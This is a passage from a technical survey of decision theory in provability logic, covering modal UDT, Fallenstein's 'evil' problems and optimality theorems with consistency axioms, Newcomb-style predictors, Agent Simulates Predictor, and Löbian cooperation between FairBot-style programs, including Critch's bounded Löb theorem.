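Whether modal UDT made a mistake depends on how we define what action 1 would have led to. If we replace the agent with a different program that takes action 1, that program gets the best outcome, so modal UDT made a mistake. We could instead keep the same agent and say that an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that taking the action implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. By that definition, action 1 leads to the worst outcome and action 2 to the middle one, so the agent chose correctly.

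The second definition sometimes gives no answer. In the problem about the consistency of PA, with action 1 listed first, PA proves no outcome for action 1, so we at least have a warning that the choice may be poor. In the three-outcome problem, the definition gives an answer for both actions, so we have no such warning.

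## Problems built against the agent, and what stronger axioms repair

The last problem in the previous section was fair, but PA couldn't prove that it was, and modal UDT got only the middle outcome. In 2014 Fallenstein showed that no theory of this kind gets the best outcome on every problem, even among problems that PA can prove to be fair, and that for each of these problems there is a true axiom that lets modal UDT get the best outcome when added to PA.

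### Theories and problems as formulas

To prove something about all decision theories, we have to define them separately from decision problems. A decision theory defines an agent's action in terms of an unspecified world, and a decision problem defines the world's outcome in terms of an unspecified agent. Fallenstein writes both as formulas of provability logic (GL). Suppose there are m actions and n outcomes, with outcome 1 the best and outcome n the worst.

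- An agent is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ without variables, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
- A world is a list U₁, …, Uₙ of the same kind, where Uⱼ means that outcome j occurs.
- A modal decision problem is a list P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where a stands for the variables a₁, …, aₘ. If we replace these variables with an agent's formulas, we get a world.
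- A modal decision theory is a list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u stands for the variables u₁, …, uₙ and every uⱼ is inside a box. If we replace these variables with a world's formulas, we get an agent.

The boxes let a theory use what PA proves about the world without running it, as in modal UDT. To find what T does in P, we solve A ⇔ T(P(A)), which stands for one equivalence per action. The fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Modal UDT is a modal decision theory, and so is the constant theory that always takes action 2, in which T₂ is ⊤ and the other formulas are ⊥.

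A problem is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ⇔ b) ⇒ (P(a) ⇔ P(b)),

where a ⇔ b means that aᵢ ⇔ bᵢ for every i. It follows that if two agents take the same action at some world in the chain of worlds, they get the same outcome there, whatever they do at other worlds. A problem always passes this test if its variables occur only outside boxes, since the formula is then a law of propositional logic. Newcomb's problem passes if Omega predicts by running the agent.

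Some fair problems fail the test, because GL lets us replace a formula with an equivalent one only if the equivalence is provable. One example is the three-outcome problem in the previous section, whose payoff depends on whether PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.

### The evil problem

drnickbone had argued informally that one can design a fair problem to defeat any given theory. Fallenstein's version, called an "evil" problem, works for any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes. The player gets outcome 2 if its action is the same as the one T takes in this very problem, and outcome 1 if it is different.

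To make the self-reference precise, let b stand for T's action and define a list F(a, b) as follows:

- F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ⇔ b).
- F₂(a, b) is a ⇔ b.
- Any other Fⱼ(a, b) is ⊥.

The rest of the construction takes five steps:

1. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a list B such that GL proves B ⇔ T(F(B, B)).
2. Let the problem P(a) be F(a, B).
3. Then P(B) is F(B, B), so B ⇔ T(P(B)). This is the equation for what T does in P, so B is T's action.
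4. T's outcome is given by F(B, B), which is always outcome 2.
5. B contains no variables, so the variables of P occur only outside boxes. P is therefore provably extensional.

T takes some action in P, and a constant theory that takes any other action gets outcome 1. Since T could be any modal decision theory, no modal decision theory gets the best available outcome in every provably extensional problem.

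Suppose modal UDT faces its own evil problem, with two outcomes and two actions, action 1 listed first. By step 4, GL proves that the outcome is always 2, so modal UDT acts as it would if its actions had no effect on the outcome.

- **World 0:** Every boxed statement is true, so the agent acts on "action 1 brings outcome 1" and takes action 1.
- **World 1:** That implication was false at world 0. "Action 2 brings outcome 1" was vacuously true there, so the agent takes action 2.
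- **World 2 and later:** Both of these implications have now failed, so the agent acts on "action 1 brings outcome 2" and takes action 1.

Modal UDT therefore takes action 1 and gets outcome 2, while a program that always takes action 2 gets outcome 1.

### Is it the theory's fault?

The same argument works without formal logic. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) supposes that some theory XDT is never worse than any other in a fair problem. A player must choose between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, which is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise.

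- If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 and could have had $2,000.
- If XDT permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and could have had $1,000.
- If XDT permits both, the opaque box is empty. A theory that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as XDT, and better whenever an XDT follower takes the opaque box.

Choosing at random doesn't help, because the contents depend on what XDT permits, not on what any player does. If XDT's advice depends on the player's prior beliefs, one can build the problem around a particular set of beliefs.

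It's hard to call this problem unfair. Whoever fills the box needs to know what XDT recommends but nothing about the player, and every player has the same options with the same results. Skalse points out that no one can give the reply here that a causal decision theorist can give in Newcomb's problem, that the people who left with a million had better options to begin with.

One could still say that followers of different theories face different problems because, if they know which theory they follow, they have different expectations about their own actions and the boxes. Skalse finds this plausible, but notes that it would also rule out some familiar comparisons. An evidential and a causal decision theorist who can predict their own choices in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about the opaque box, so we couldn't say that one does better than the other in the same problem.

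The result also depends on what we compare T with. A different program in T's place could get outcome 1. But if T itself had returned another action, the action it has to differ from would also have changed, and T would still have gotten outcome 2. Fallenstein notes that evil problems look much less troubling on this second comparison. XDT has a similar defence, since its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and nothing if it recommends the opaque one. However, if XDT recommends the transparent box, followers of another theory are right to take the opaque one. The rational choice would then depend on which theory a person already follows, and Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this without saying that followers of different theories face different problems.

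Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, use the recursion theorem in a similar way against tests of self-modification. Such a test reads the code of a program p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and accepts or rejects q. Say that a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise, and let p score 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a q that runs the test on p and its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts q and 1 if the test rejects it. So every test either accepts a replacement that is no better than p or rejects one that is better. As with an evil problem, q is built to defeat one particular test, and a different test may judge it correctly. But this argument applies only to tests that are ordinary programs that halt, whereas an evil problem defeats agents that have a provability oracle. Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee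 by limiting the number of proposals and the running time, but it covers only what a program does within the time limit.

### A true axiom for every problem

Fallenstein's positive theorem is about modal UDT with a stronger formal system:

*For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true formula φ without variables such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any agent can get in P.*

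PA + φ is PA with φ as an extra axiom. It proves ψ if and only if PA proves φ ⇒ ψ, so we can express the new searches in GL by writing □(φ ⇒ ψ) instead of □ψ. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had already proved a version for limited proof lengths.

The axiom states the payoffs. Let f(i) be the outcome that a program gets in P if it always takes action i. Then φ is the statement that always taking action 1 leads to outcome f(1), always taking action 2 leads to f(2), and so on for every action. Let i\* be a best action.

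1. PA + φ proves A = i\* ⇒ U = f(i\*). If the agent takes i\*, then by provable extensionality it gets the same outcome as a program that always takes i\*, and φ says that this outcome is f(i\*).
2. PA + φ is sound, because PA is sound and φ is true. The guarantee for modal UDT therefore holds in PA + φ too, and the agent gets f(i\*) or better.
3. Since f(i\*) is the best outcome anyone can get, the agent gets exactly that.

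We can try this on the evil problem for ordinary modal UDT. In this problem, action 1 really leads to outcome 2 and action 2 really leads to outcome 1, so φ amounts to "ordinary modal UDT takes action 1". The table shows what happens if the player is modal UDT in PA + φ.

| World | φ | Ordinary modal UDT | Player | Player's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True | Action 1 | Action 1 | 2 |
| 1 | False | Action 2 | Action 2 | 2 |
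| 2 and later | True | Action 1 | Action 2 | 1 |

At world 1, the player has ruled out "action 1 brings outcome 1" and takes action 2 because "action 2 brings outcome 1" was vacuously true at world 0. This second implication is false at world 1, but so is φ, and a proof in PA + φ has to be correct only where φ is true. The player therefore keeps taking action 2, and from world 2 on it gets the best outcome. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the corresponding axiom lets modal UDT take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

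### The axiom depends on the problem

The theorem gives a suitable axiom for each problem, but no single axiom suits every problem. For any fixed φ, modal UDT in PA + φ is also a modal decision theory, so it has an evil problem, on which it gets outcome 2. Another axiom would repair that failure, but the agent using the new axiom has its own evil problem.

An axiom written to account for the evil problem built against the agent that uses it can be false. Suppose there are two actions. By the fixed-point theorem, there is a sentence φ equivalent to "always taking action 2 brings outcome 1 in the evil problem for modal UDT in PA + φ". If φ were true, the proof above would apply and the agent would get outcome 1 in its own evil problem, which is impossible. So φ is false. Evaluating φ on the chain with action 1 listed first shows that it is true only at world 0, so φ is equivalent to "PA is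 inconsistent".

### Doing as well as a known rival

Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version of the theorem, which compares modal UDT with one other decision theory at a time. Let T be any modal decision theory and P a provably extensional problem. Suppose φ is true, and PA + φ proves that T takes action i in P and gets outcome j. Then modal UDT in PA + φ gets outcome j or better.

Fallenstein's proof is almost the same as before. PA + φ proves that T gets outcome j by taking action i. By provable extensionality, any other agent that takes action i also gets outcome j. So PA + φ proves A = i ⇒ U = j for modal UDT, and the search stops at this implication or an earlier one.

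This version requires less of φ, which no longer has to give the payoff of every action. We get the original theorem back if the rival is a constant theory that takes the best action. The stronger version also implies that if modal UDT loses to a rival in a provably extensional problem, its formal system can't prove what the rival does or can't prove what the rival gets. In the evil problem for modal UDT, PA can prove that the constant theory takes action 2, since we defined it that way, but can't prove that doing so brings outcome 1.

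One reason to judge agents by this standard comes from a discussion of problems where Omega simulates a UDT agent. A commenter observed that a rival that wins by working out what the UDT agent does has to think for longer than the UDT agent, and it would be no surprise if an agent with eleven years to think did better than one with ten. The commenter also argued that a UDT agent that learned its rival's decision could do just as well, but soon withdrew this because Omega could simulate a UDT agent that had learned the rival's decision. Christiano's version of the theorem avoids this difficulty by requiring that the agent also be able to prove the rival's outcome.

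### Consistency statements instead of special axioms

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the special axioms are unnecessary. The notation □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. On the chain, □ⁿ⊥ is true at worlds 0 to n − 1 and false from world n on. PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ therefore proves exactly the variable-free formulas that are true at world n and every later world.

The axiom φ from the optimality theorem is true and has no variables, so it is true at every world from some point on. PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ therefore proves φ when n is large enough, and modal UDT can use ¬□ⁿ⊥ instead of φ. The guarantee still holds for any larger n, because every statement of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true if PA is sound.

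For n = 1, the statement means that PA is consistent. For n = 2, it means that PA remains consistent if we add the axiom "PA is consistent", which Nisan assumed. In general, PA + ¬□ⁿ⊥ is equivalent to a system called PA + n, where PA + 0 is PA and each later system adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent.

In our example, φ is true from world 2 on, so PA + 2 is enough. PA + 1 also works, although it doesn't prove φ. According to a comment on Fallenstein's improved theorem, the optimality result should also hold for a version of modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

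### Not knowing which axiom to use

An axiom that lists the payoffs gives away most of the answer, but the theorem still rules out one kind of failure. Although PA could already prove both true payoffs in the 5-and-10 problem, the agent that took the $5 stopped at a spurious proof, so adding the payoffs as axioms wouldn't have helped it. Modal UDT, by contrast, makes good use of such facts if its formal system can prove them.

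Someone who has the problem P, with a blank where the agent goes, can try each constant program in the blank and doesn't need the theorem. Modal UDT receives only the finished world, with the blank already filled, so it has to prove what follows from its actions.

The strength of the agent's starting system therefore matters. Let Eₙ be the evil problem for modal UDT in PA + n, again with two actions, two outcomes and action 1 listed first. On the chain, the agent that Eₙ is built against takes action 2 at world n + 1 and action 1 at every other world. So in each of these problems, action 2 in fact leads to outcome 1. The table gives the outcomes for several players.

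| Player | E₀ | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT in PA | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT in PA + 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT in PA + 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always takes action 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern continues, so modal UDT in PA + k succeeds in the first k problems and fails in the rest. The constant program succeeds in every Eₙ, but only because we knew which action to give it. It would fail in a problem that rewards action 1.

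A programmer can choose a safe n if the problems have bounded complexity. A formula without boxes or variables has the same value at every world, and each layer of boxes makes the value settle at most one world later. If the formulas that define a problem have boxes nested at most d deep, φ settles by world d, and PA + d is strong enough. Modal UDT in PA + d is therefore optimal in all provably extensional problems of this complexity. Its own evil problem isn't among them, because that problem needs more deeply nested boxes.

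*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* also considers an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which moves to the next, stronger system in the series each time a search fails. Later searches can then use the consistency of the earlier systems to prove that the earlier searches found nothing. But the agent makes at most one search for each pair of an action and an outcome, so it uses only finitely many of these systems. It is still a modal decision theory and has an evil problem.

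An agent could use all the statements ¬□ⁿ⊥ as axioms. This system is sound and proves the corresponding φ for every provably extensional modal problem, so by the same proof the agent gets the best outcome in all of them. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the agent isn't a modal decision theory. It searches for proofs from these infinitely many axioms, and no formula of GL can express such a search. In a richer language that can express it, one can build an evil problem for this agent too.

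## Predictors and players that reason about the agent

Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers provably extensional problems, where the world may run the agent but the payoff can't depend on what can be proved about the agent. Omega could instead predict the agent by finding a proof about its program. Two programs that take the same action can then get different payoffs, because PA may prove what one does but not what the other does. Modal UDT still gets the best outcome that PA can prove follows from one of its actions, but that outcome may be poor, and sometimes PA can't prove that any outcome follows from any action.

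### A predictor that needs a proof

Suppose Omega fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. A program that always takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000. The table shows what modal UDT does on the chain of worlds if its default is to take both boxes.

| World | Opaque box alone listed first | Both boxes listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opaque only, $1,000,000 | Both, $1,001,000 |
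| 1 | Both, $1,001,000 | Both, $1,000 |
| 2 | Both, $1,000 | Opaque only, $0 |
| 3 | Opaque only, $0 | Opaque only, $0 |
| 4 and later | Both, $1,000 | Opaque only, $0 |

The box is full at world 0 whatever the agent does. At later worlds it is full only if the agent took the opaque box alone at every lower world. In the middle column, all eight action-outcome implications have failed by world 4, so the agent takes its default action. In the right-hand column, one implication, "taking only the opaque box brings $0", never fails, so the agent acts on it and takes an empty box. When Omega runs the agent instead, modal UDT gets $1,000,000 whichever option it lists first.

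One could look for a better modal decision theory, but none is best on all problems of this kind. Consider two problems, each with a good and a bad outcome. One brings the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the other if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. For each problem there is a constant theory that wins it, but no modal decision theory wins both:

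1. A modal decision theory uses facts about the world only inside boxes. Every boxed statement is true at world 0, so the theory takes the same action there in both problems.
2. PA proves that an agent takes an action only if the agent takes it at every world, including world 0.
3. The theory therefore gets the good outcome in at most one of the problems.

Modal UDT with action 1 listed first wins the problem that rewards action 1. In the problem that rewards action 2, it takes action 1 at worlds 0 and 1, and action 2 at all later worlds. So it does take the rewarded action, but PA can't prove this, and the agent gets the bad outcome.

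### Predictors with consistency axioms

A predictor that reasons in PA + n can disregard every world below n. This matters when one theory must handle both the Newcomb problem above and a version with the two action labels exchanged. If the predictor uses PA, no modal decision theory gets $1,000,000 in both versions, because any such theory takes the same action at world 0 in each. If the predictor uses PA + 1, a theory that takes action 1 if PA proves that the payoff is not $1,001,000, and action 2 otherwise, gets $1,000,000 in both versions.

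At world 0 this theory takes action 1. If action 1 means taking only the opaque box, the payoff is $1,000,000 and the theory keeps taking action 1. If action 1 means taking both boxes, the payoff at world 0 is $1,001,000, so the theory switches to action 2 at world 1 and keeps taking it. In both versions it takes only the opaque box from world 1 on, and PA + 1 can prove that.

The theory uses the payoff at world 0 to determine which version it is in. That payoff does not distinguish the two problems that reward only a proof. If their predictor uses PA + n, the outcome is good at worlds 0 to n whatever the agent does. A theory that does one thing if a proof search succeeds and another if it fails will therefore act the same way in both problems at world n. The predictor's proof also requires the right action at world n, so no modal decision theory wins both problems, however large n is.

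Adding consistency axioms also doesn't guarantee that the predictor can work out what modal UDT does. Suppose action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA + n proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. With action 1 listed first, modal UDT takes action 1 at worlds 0 to n + 1 and action 2 at all later worlds, so it does take action 2, but PA + n can't prove that it does.

### The agent that knows too much

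A predictor with limited power causes a different problem. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed "agent simulates predictor", which he had distilled from Prisoner's Dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Slepnev brought it to a wider audience in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Here is one version:

```
def U():
    if S_proves_within("A() = 1", N):
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
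        opaque = 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

The predictor checks the proofs in S up to length N and fills the opaque box only if one of them shows that the agent takes just that box. Let the agent follow Slepnev's 2010 algorithm, which lists the action-outcome implications it can prove within its own limit M and takes the action from the one with the highest utility. Suppose M is so much larger than N that the agent can trace the predictor's whole run.

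1. The agent proves either that the box is full or that it is empty.
2. Suppose the box is full. The agent then has a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. Nothing pays more, and the algorithm always gets the highest utility on its list, so it takes both. But the predictor filled the box because it had proved that the agent takes one, so S would be unsound.
3. The box is therefore empty. The agent has a proof that taking both boxes brings $1,000, so it gets at least that much, and it can do so only by taking both.

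The agent gets $1,000. A program consisting only of "return 1" gets $1,000,000, because the predictor easily finds a proof of what the program does.

Since the agent can compute the prediction, it treats the prediction as fixed and considers only which action is better given the contents of the box. It therefore takes both boxes whatever the prediction is. A predictor can deduce this without following the agent's calculations, and so leave the box empty.

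### Is the problem fair?

Agent Simulates Predictor is not a fair problem by the definition used here. Two programs can both return 1, one immediately and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, and only the first gets the million. Chris Leong pointed out in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the prediction here also depends on whether the agent's algorithm is simple enough to predict. One person who replied had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. This problem fits into none of them, and he had found no fair class made up of ordinary programs.

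Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem was badly posed. One said that a predictor should have access only to the agent's strategy (its mapping from observations to decisions), not to the theory that produced the strategy. Another saw a contradiction, since the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent assumes that the prediction would be the same whatever it chose. The two are compatible, because an agent can fail to treat a correct prediction as depending on its choice.

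The main argument for taking the problem seriously is that it resembles bargaining. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein describe, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows the agent is a powerful predictor, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the human couldn't have predicted the agent in any detail.

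Leong thought that dealing with other agents can simply go this way. His critic in the same discussion saw no reason to define fairness so that it excludes a problem that looks solvable, and preferred to look for the theory that does best on the mix of problems an agent will meet. Leong suspected that doing well here would mean doing worse elsewhere. The critic answered that an agent using a combined theory could first work out what kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. This works only if the extra step doesn't make the agent too complicated to predict.

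Another version depends only on the agent's policy. The agent and the predictor face a long series of these problems, both know what happened in all the earlier rounds, and the predictor learns from this record. If the agent consistently takes one box, the predictor will eventually predict that it will do so, whatever its source code looks like.

### Who can trust whose proofs

The agent's loss doesn't depend only on computing power. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong user orthonormal, compares two cases in which one side reasons in PA and the other in ZFC, which can prove that PA is sound. In both cases, Omega looks for a proof of either choice and leaves the box empty if it finds none. The agent tries the payoffs from best to worst, as modal UDT does.

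In the successful case, Omega searches all proofs in PA, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to some large length N. Because of this limit the agent always halts, so PA can prove what it does by tracing its run. ZFC can prove this and can also prove that PA is sound. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, and from this the agent proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes one box. Omega proves that it does, and the box is full.

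Now exchange the two search procedures, so that Omega searches proofs in ZFC up to length N and the agent searches all proofs in PA. Omega's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove what the box contains. ZFC can establish the following without knowing the prediction:

- If Omega fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
- If Omega leaves the box empty, PA proves that taking both boxes brings $1,000 and doesn't prove anything better, so the agent again takes both.

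This argument is short enough for Omega to find, so the box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

A commenter noted that the agent's system can't prove Omega's system consistent, so taking both boxes might be right. It is still worrying that PA proves "taking one box brings $0" but not "taking one box brings $1,000,000". A reader of Slepnev's post had called this kind of advantage over the agent unfair. Giving each side an axiom that the other's system is consistent wouldn't remove the advantage, because it would make both systems inconsistent.

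### Deciding before the prediction is known

If computing the prediction harms the agent, the agent might do better to decide sooner. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) proposes a way to do this, based on the argument that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. In that argument, a program computes a supposedly universal predictor's output about it and does the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong. An agent can do the same to any prediction procedure it has the resources to simulate.

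The chicken rule applies this step to the agent's own formal system, using an oracle. In Nesov's finite version, which needs no oracle, the agent searches for proofs for a fixed number of steps. If it proves that it takes a particular action, it takes a different one. If S is sound, the agent never finds such a proof within those steps.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, this also rules out misleading implications. The agent needs two useful proofs, one that action 1 brings $1,000,000 and one that action 2 brings $1,000. Let L be the length of the longer one. As with the chicken rule, a proof that action 1 brings some other amount would lead to a refutation of "A() = 1". If that proof were no longer than L, the refutation would be slightly longer than 2L. So if S is sound and the protected period covers all proofs up to the length of that refutation, S has no misleading proof of length L or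 less. The agent therefore finds the useful implications first and takes one box.

The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter pointed out that the length of the protected period is part of the agent's code, so extending it might also lengthen the proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that it could, so the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the extension. In his example, L doesn't depend on the agent's code, so this problem doesn't arise.

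To apply the idea to a weak predictor, Nesov assumes that the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it finds none. Its one-box predictions are therefore always right. The agent adds a rule to its program that makes it take both boxes if a short search shows that the predictor will predict one box. If S is sound, this rule is never triggered, so the agent doesn't know the prediction during the short search. But it may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will predict one box. If it finds this proof early, it can act at once, and its whole run is then short enough that the weak predictor may be able to follow it.

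Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict two boxes, given that the agent threatens to take both. Nesov replied that the agent would carry out the threat only if it learned the prediction outright, and the plan is for it to learn only the conditional. Dai found this answer unclear and said Slepnev did too. If the predictor does predict one box, Dai said, there is a proof of this that traces the predictor's run, and an agent that searches all proofs up to some length must find it. Nesov answered that the agent stops long before it reaches a proof of that length. The protected period is very short compared with how long the agent could keep computing.

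This answers Dai's objection if the conditional has a short proof. Nesov didn't show that it does, and he listed as an open problem a formal analysis with a proof that both sides settle on one box.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents, and thought this might defeat the whole approach. Nesov said he had described a trick with several uses, not a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent might try to make all sorts of facts unpredictable to itself, as long as it could still predict them on the assumption that it takes a given action. This might even be what it means to gain control over a fact.

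### Cooperation by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player also predicts the other. Barasz and colleagues study players that can read each other's source code. Their FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Slepnev was the first to show that they cooperate. Let A mean that one of them cooperates and B that the other does, so A ⇔ □B and B ⇔ □A. Every line below is a theorem of PA:

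1. (□A ∧ □B) ⇒ (A ∧ B), from the two definitions.
2. □(A ∧ B) ⇒ (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) ⇒ (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The result depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose instead that each player defects if and only if PA proves that the other defects. The same argument then shows that both defect.

The proof assumes nothing about the programs except the two equivalences, so the players can be written in different languages. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against such an opponent. FairBots can even use formal systems that contradict each other. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA + 1, because both systems include PA and the argument above can be carried out in PA.

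Finding these proofs can take a lot of computation, and many entrants in an actual tournament used a simpler method. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma contest between open-source programs. Many people submitted programs that searched the opponent's code for a particular string meaning "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it, and defected otherwise. Filan doubts that this makes sense on reflection, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for programs that can't do much computation.

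FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA + 1 proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The second test needs PA + 1 because FairBot would cooperate with a program that always defects if PA were inconsistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

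No player does best against every opponent, since for any player there is another that defects against that player and cooperates with everyone else. Simple modal players can be just as perverse. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. WaitFairBot defects at worlds 0 to K, and at later worlds cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K on. For any modal player that defects against a constant defector, a large enough K makes WaitFairBot indistinguishable from a constant defector up to world K. The player therefore defects at world K, so the two never reach mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some useful notion of optimality is possible despite these examples.

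### Different programs and unequal payoffs

FairBot never compares payoffs, so its success doesn't show what a UDT agent will do. The optimality theorem doesn't show this either, because the other player's action depends on proofs about the agent, so the game is not provably extensional.

Two modal UDT players can cooperate despite some differences between them. Slepnev worried in 2010 about a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player gets 2.1 for mutual cooperation and the other gets 2. Modal UDT uses only the ranking of outcomes, which is the same for both players. If they also list the actions in the same order and have the same default, PA proves that they act alike, and they cooperate.

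If one agent lists cooperation first and the other lists defection first, the result is different. The table gives each agent's action and payoff.

| World | Cooperation listed first | Defection listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 3 |
| 1 | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 |
| 2 | Defects, 3 | Cooperates, 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, 2 | Cooperates, 2 |
| 4 and later | Default | Default |

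By world 4, every implication that either agent could act on has failed. PA therefore proves no outcome for any action, and modal UDT's guarantee is vacuous. The agents get 2 each if both cooperate by default and 1 each if both defect by default.

Players can also fail because they want different agreements. Suppose that two players each choose left or right. Both choosing left pays the first player 2 and the second player 1, both choosing right pays them 1 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. Each insists on its preferred side if it can prove that the other will choose that side, and otherwise gives way:

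- The first player chooses left if PA proves that the second chooses left, and otherwise right.
- The second player chooses right if PA proves that the first chooses right, and otherwise left.

At world 0 every proof search succeeds, so the first player chooses left and the second chooses right. From world 1 on, both searches fail and each player gives way to the other's preferred agreement, so the first chooses right, the second chooses left, and they get nothing.

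Two programs can use Löb's theorem to reach an agreement that both aim at, but the theorem doesn't determine which agreement that is. In the game with numbers from 0 to 10, any two numbers that add up to 10 give an agreement that neither player can improve on alone. Barasz and colleagues observe that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn other finite games into bargaining or coordination problems of this sort, but they don't say how to solve them. They expect the problem to be even harder when three agents must divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the split.

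## Agents with limited computation or with probabilities

FairBot needs an oracle because its search never ends if no proof exists. An actual program has to stop searching at some point, or estimate how likely each outcome is instead of looking for proofs. Most of the guarantees so far are theorems about outcomes, such as what an agent does or what payoff it gets. For agents that use probabilities, there are also theorems about stability, which show that an agent has no reason to change its own program.

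### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Let □ₖP mean that S proves P with a proof of at most k characters. An ordinary program can decide whether □ₖP is true by checking every string up to that length. Let FairBotₖ be FairBot restricted to searching for proofs of at most k characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of FairBotₖ do when k is large. All of them either expected both programs to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

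We can't answer the question by just replacing □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem. For any particular k and P, S proves □ₖP ⇒ P. Either P has a proof of at most k characters, in which case S proves P, or S can check all strings of at most k characters and prove that none of them is a proof of P. So if Löb's theorem held in this form, S would prove every statement.

Critch's version requires one proof that covers every k. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let n be a limit that grows with k. If S proves

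□ₙp(k) ⇒ p(k) for every k,

and n grows fast enough, then there is some number K such that S proves p(k) for every k above K. The argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. It uses a second limit m, which also grows with k but more slowly than n.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L(k) that is equivalent to □ₘL(k) ⇒ p(k) for every k.
2. Suppose L(k) has a proof of at most m characters. S can check that proof and so prove □ₘL(k). Combining the two with line 1 gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than n characters if k is large.
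3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So □ₘL(k) ⇒ p(k), which is L(k) by line 1.
4. We now have a single proof of L(k) for all large k. To get L(k) for a particular k, we only need to add a line containing that number, which takes about log k characters. For large k, the whole proof is shorter than m characters.
5. So □ₘL(k) is true, and p(k) follows by line 3.

Line 4 requires m to grow faster than log k. Line 2 requires n to grow faster than the length of the proof that S needs to verify an m-character proof. Critch expects this length to be roughly proportional to m in practical proof systems, so any n that grows faster than log k should be enough.

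Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". FairBotₖ's code implies □ₖp(k) ⇒ p(k) for every k, so two copies cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small for any proof of p(k), they defect. Critch proves the same for programs with different code and different limits, provided that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other does, and searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

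### What carries over and what it costs

Slepnev's 2010 algorithm doesn't need an oracle, and modal UDT's optimality theorem also has a version for limited proof lengths. Critch thinks many more consequences of Löb's theorem, perhaps all the theorems of provability logic, have such versions, but he doesn't prove this.

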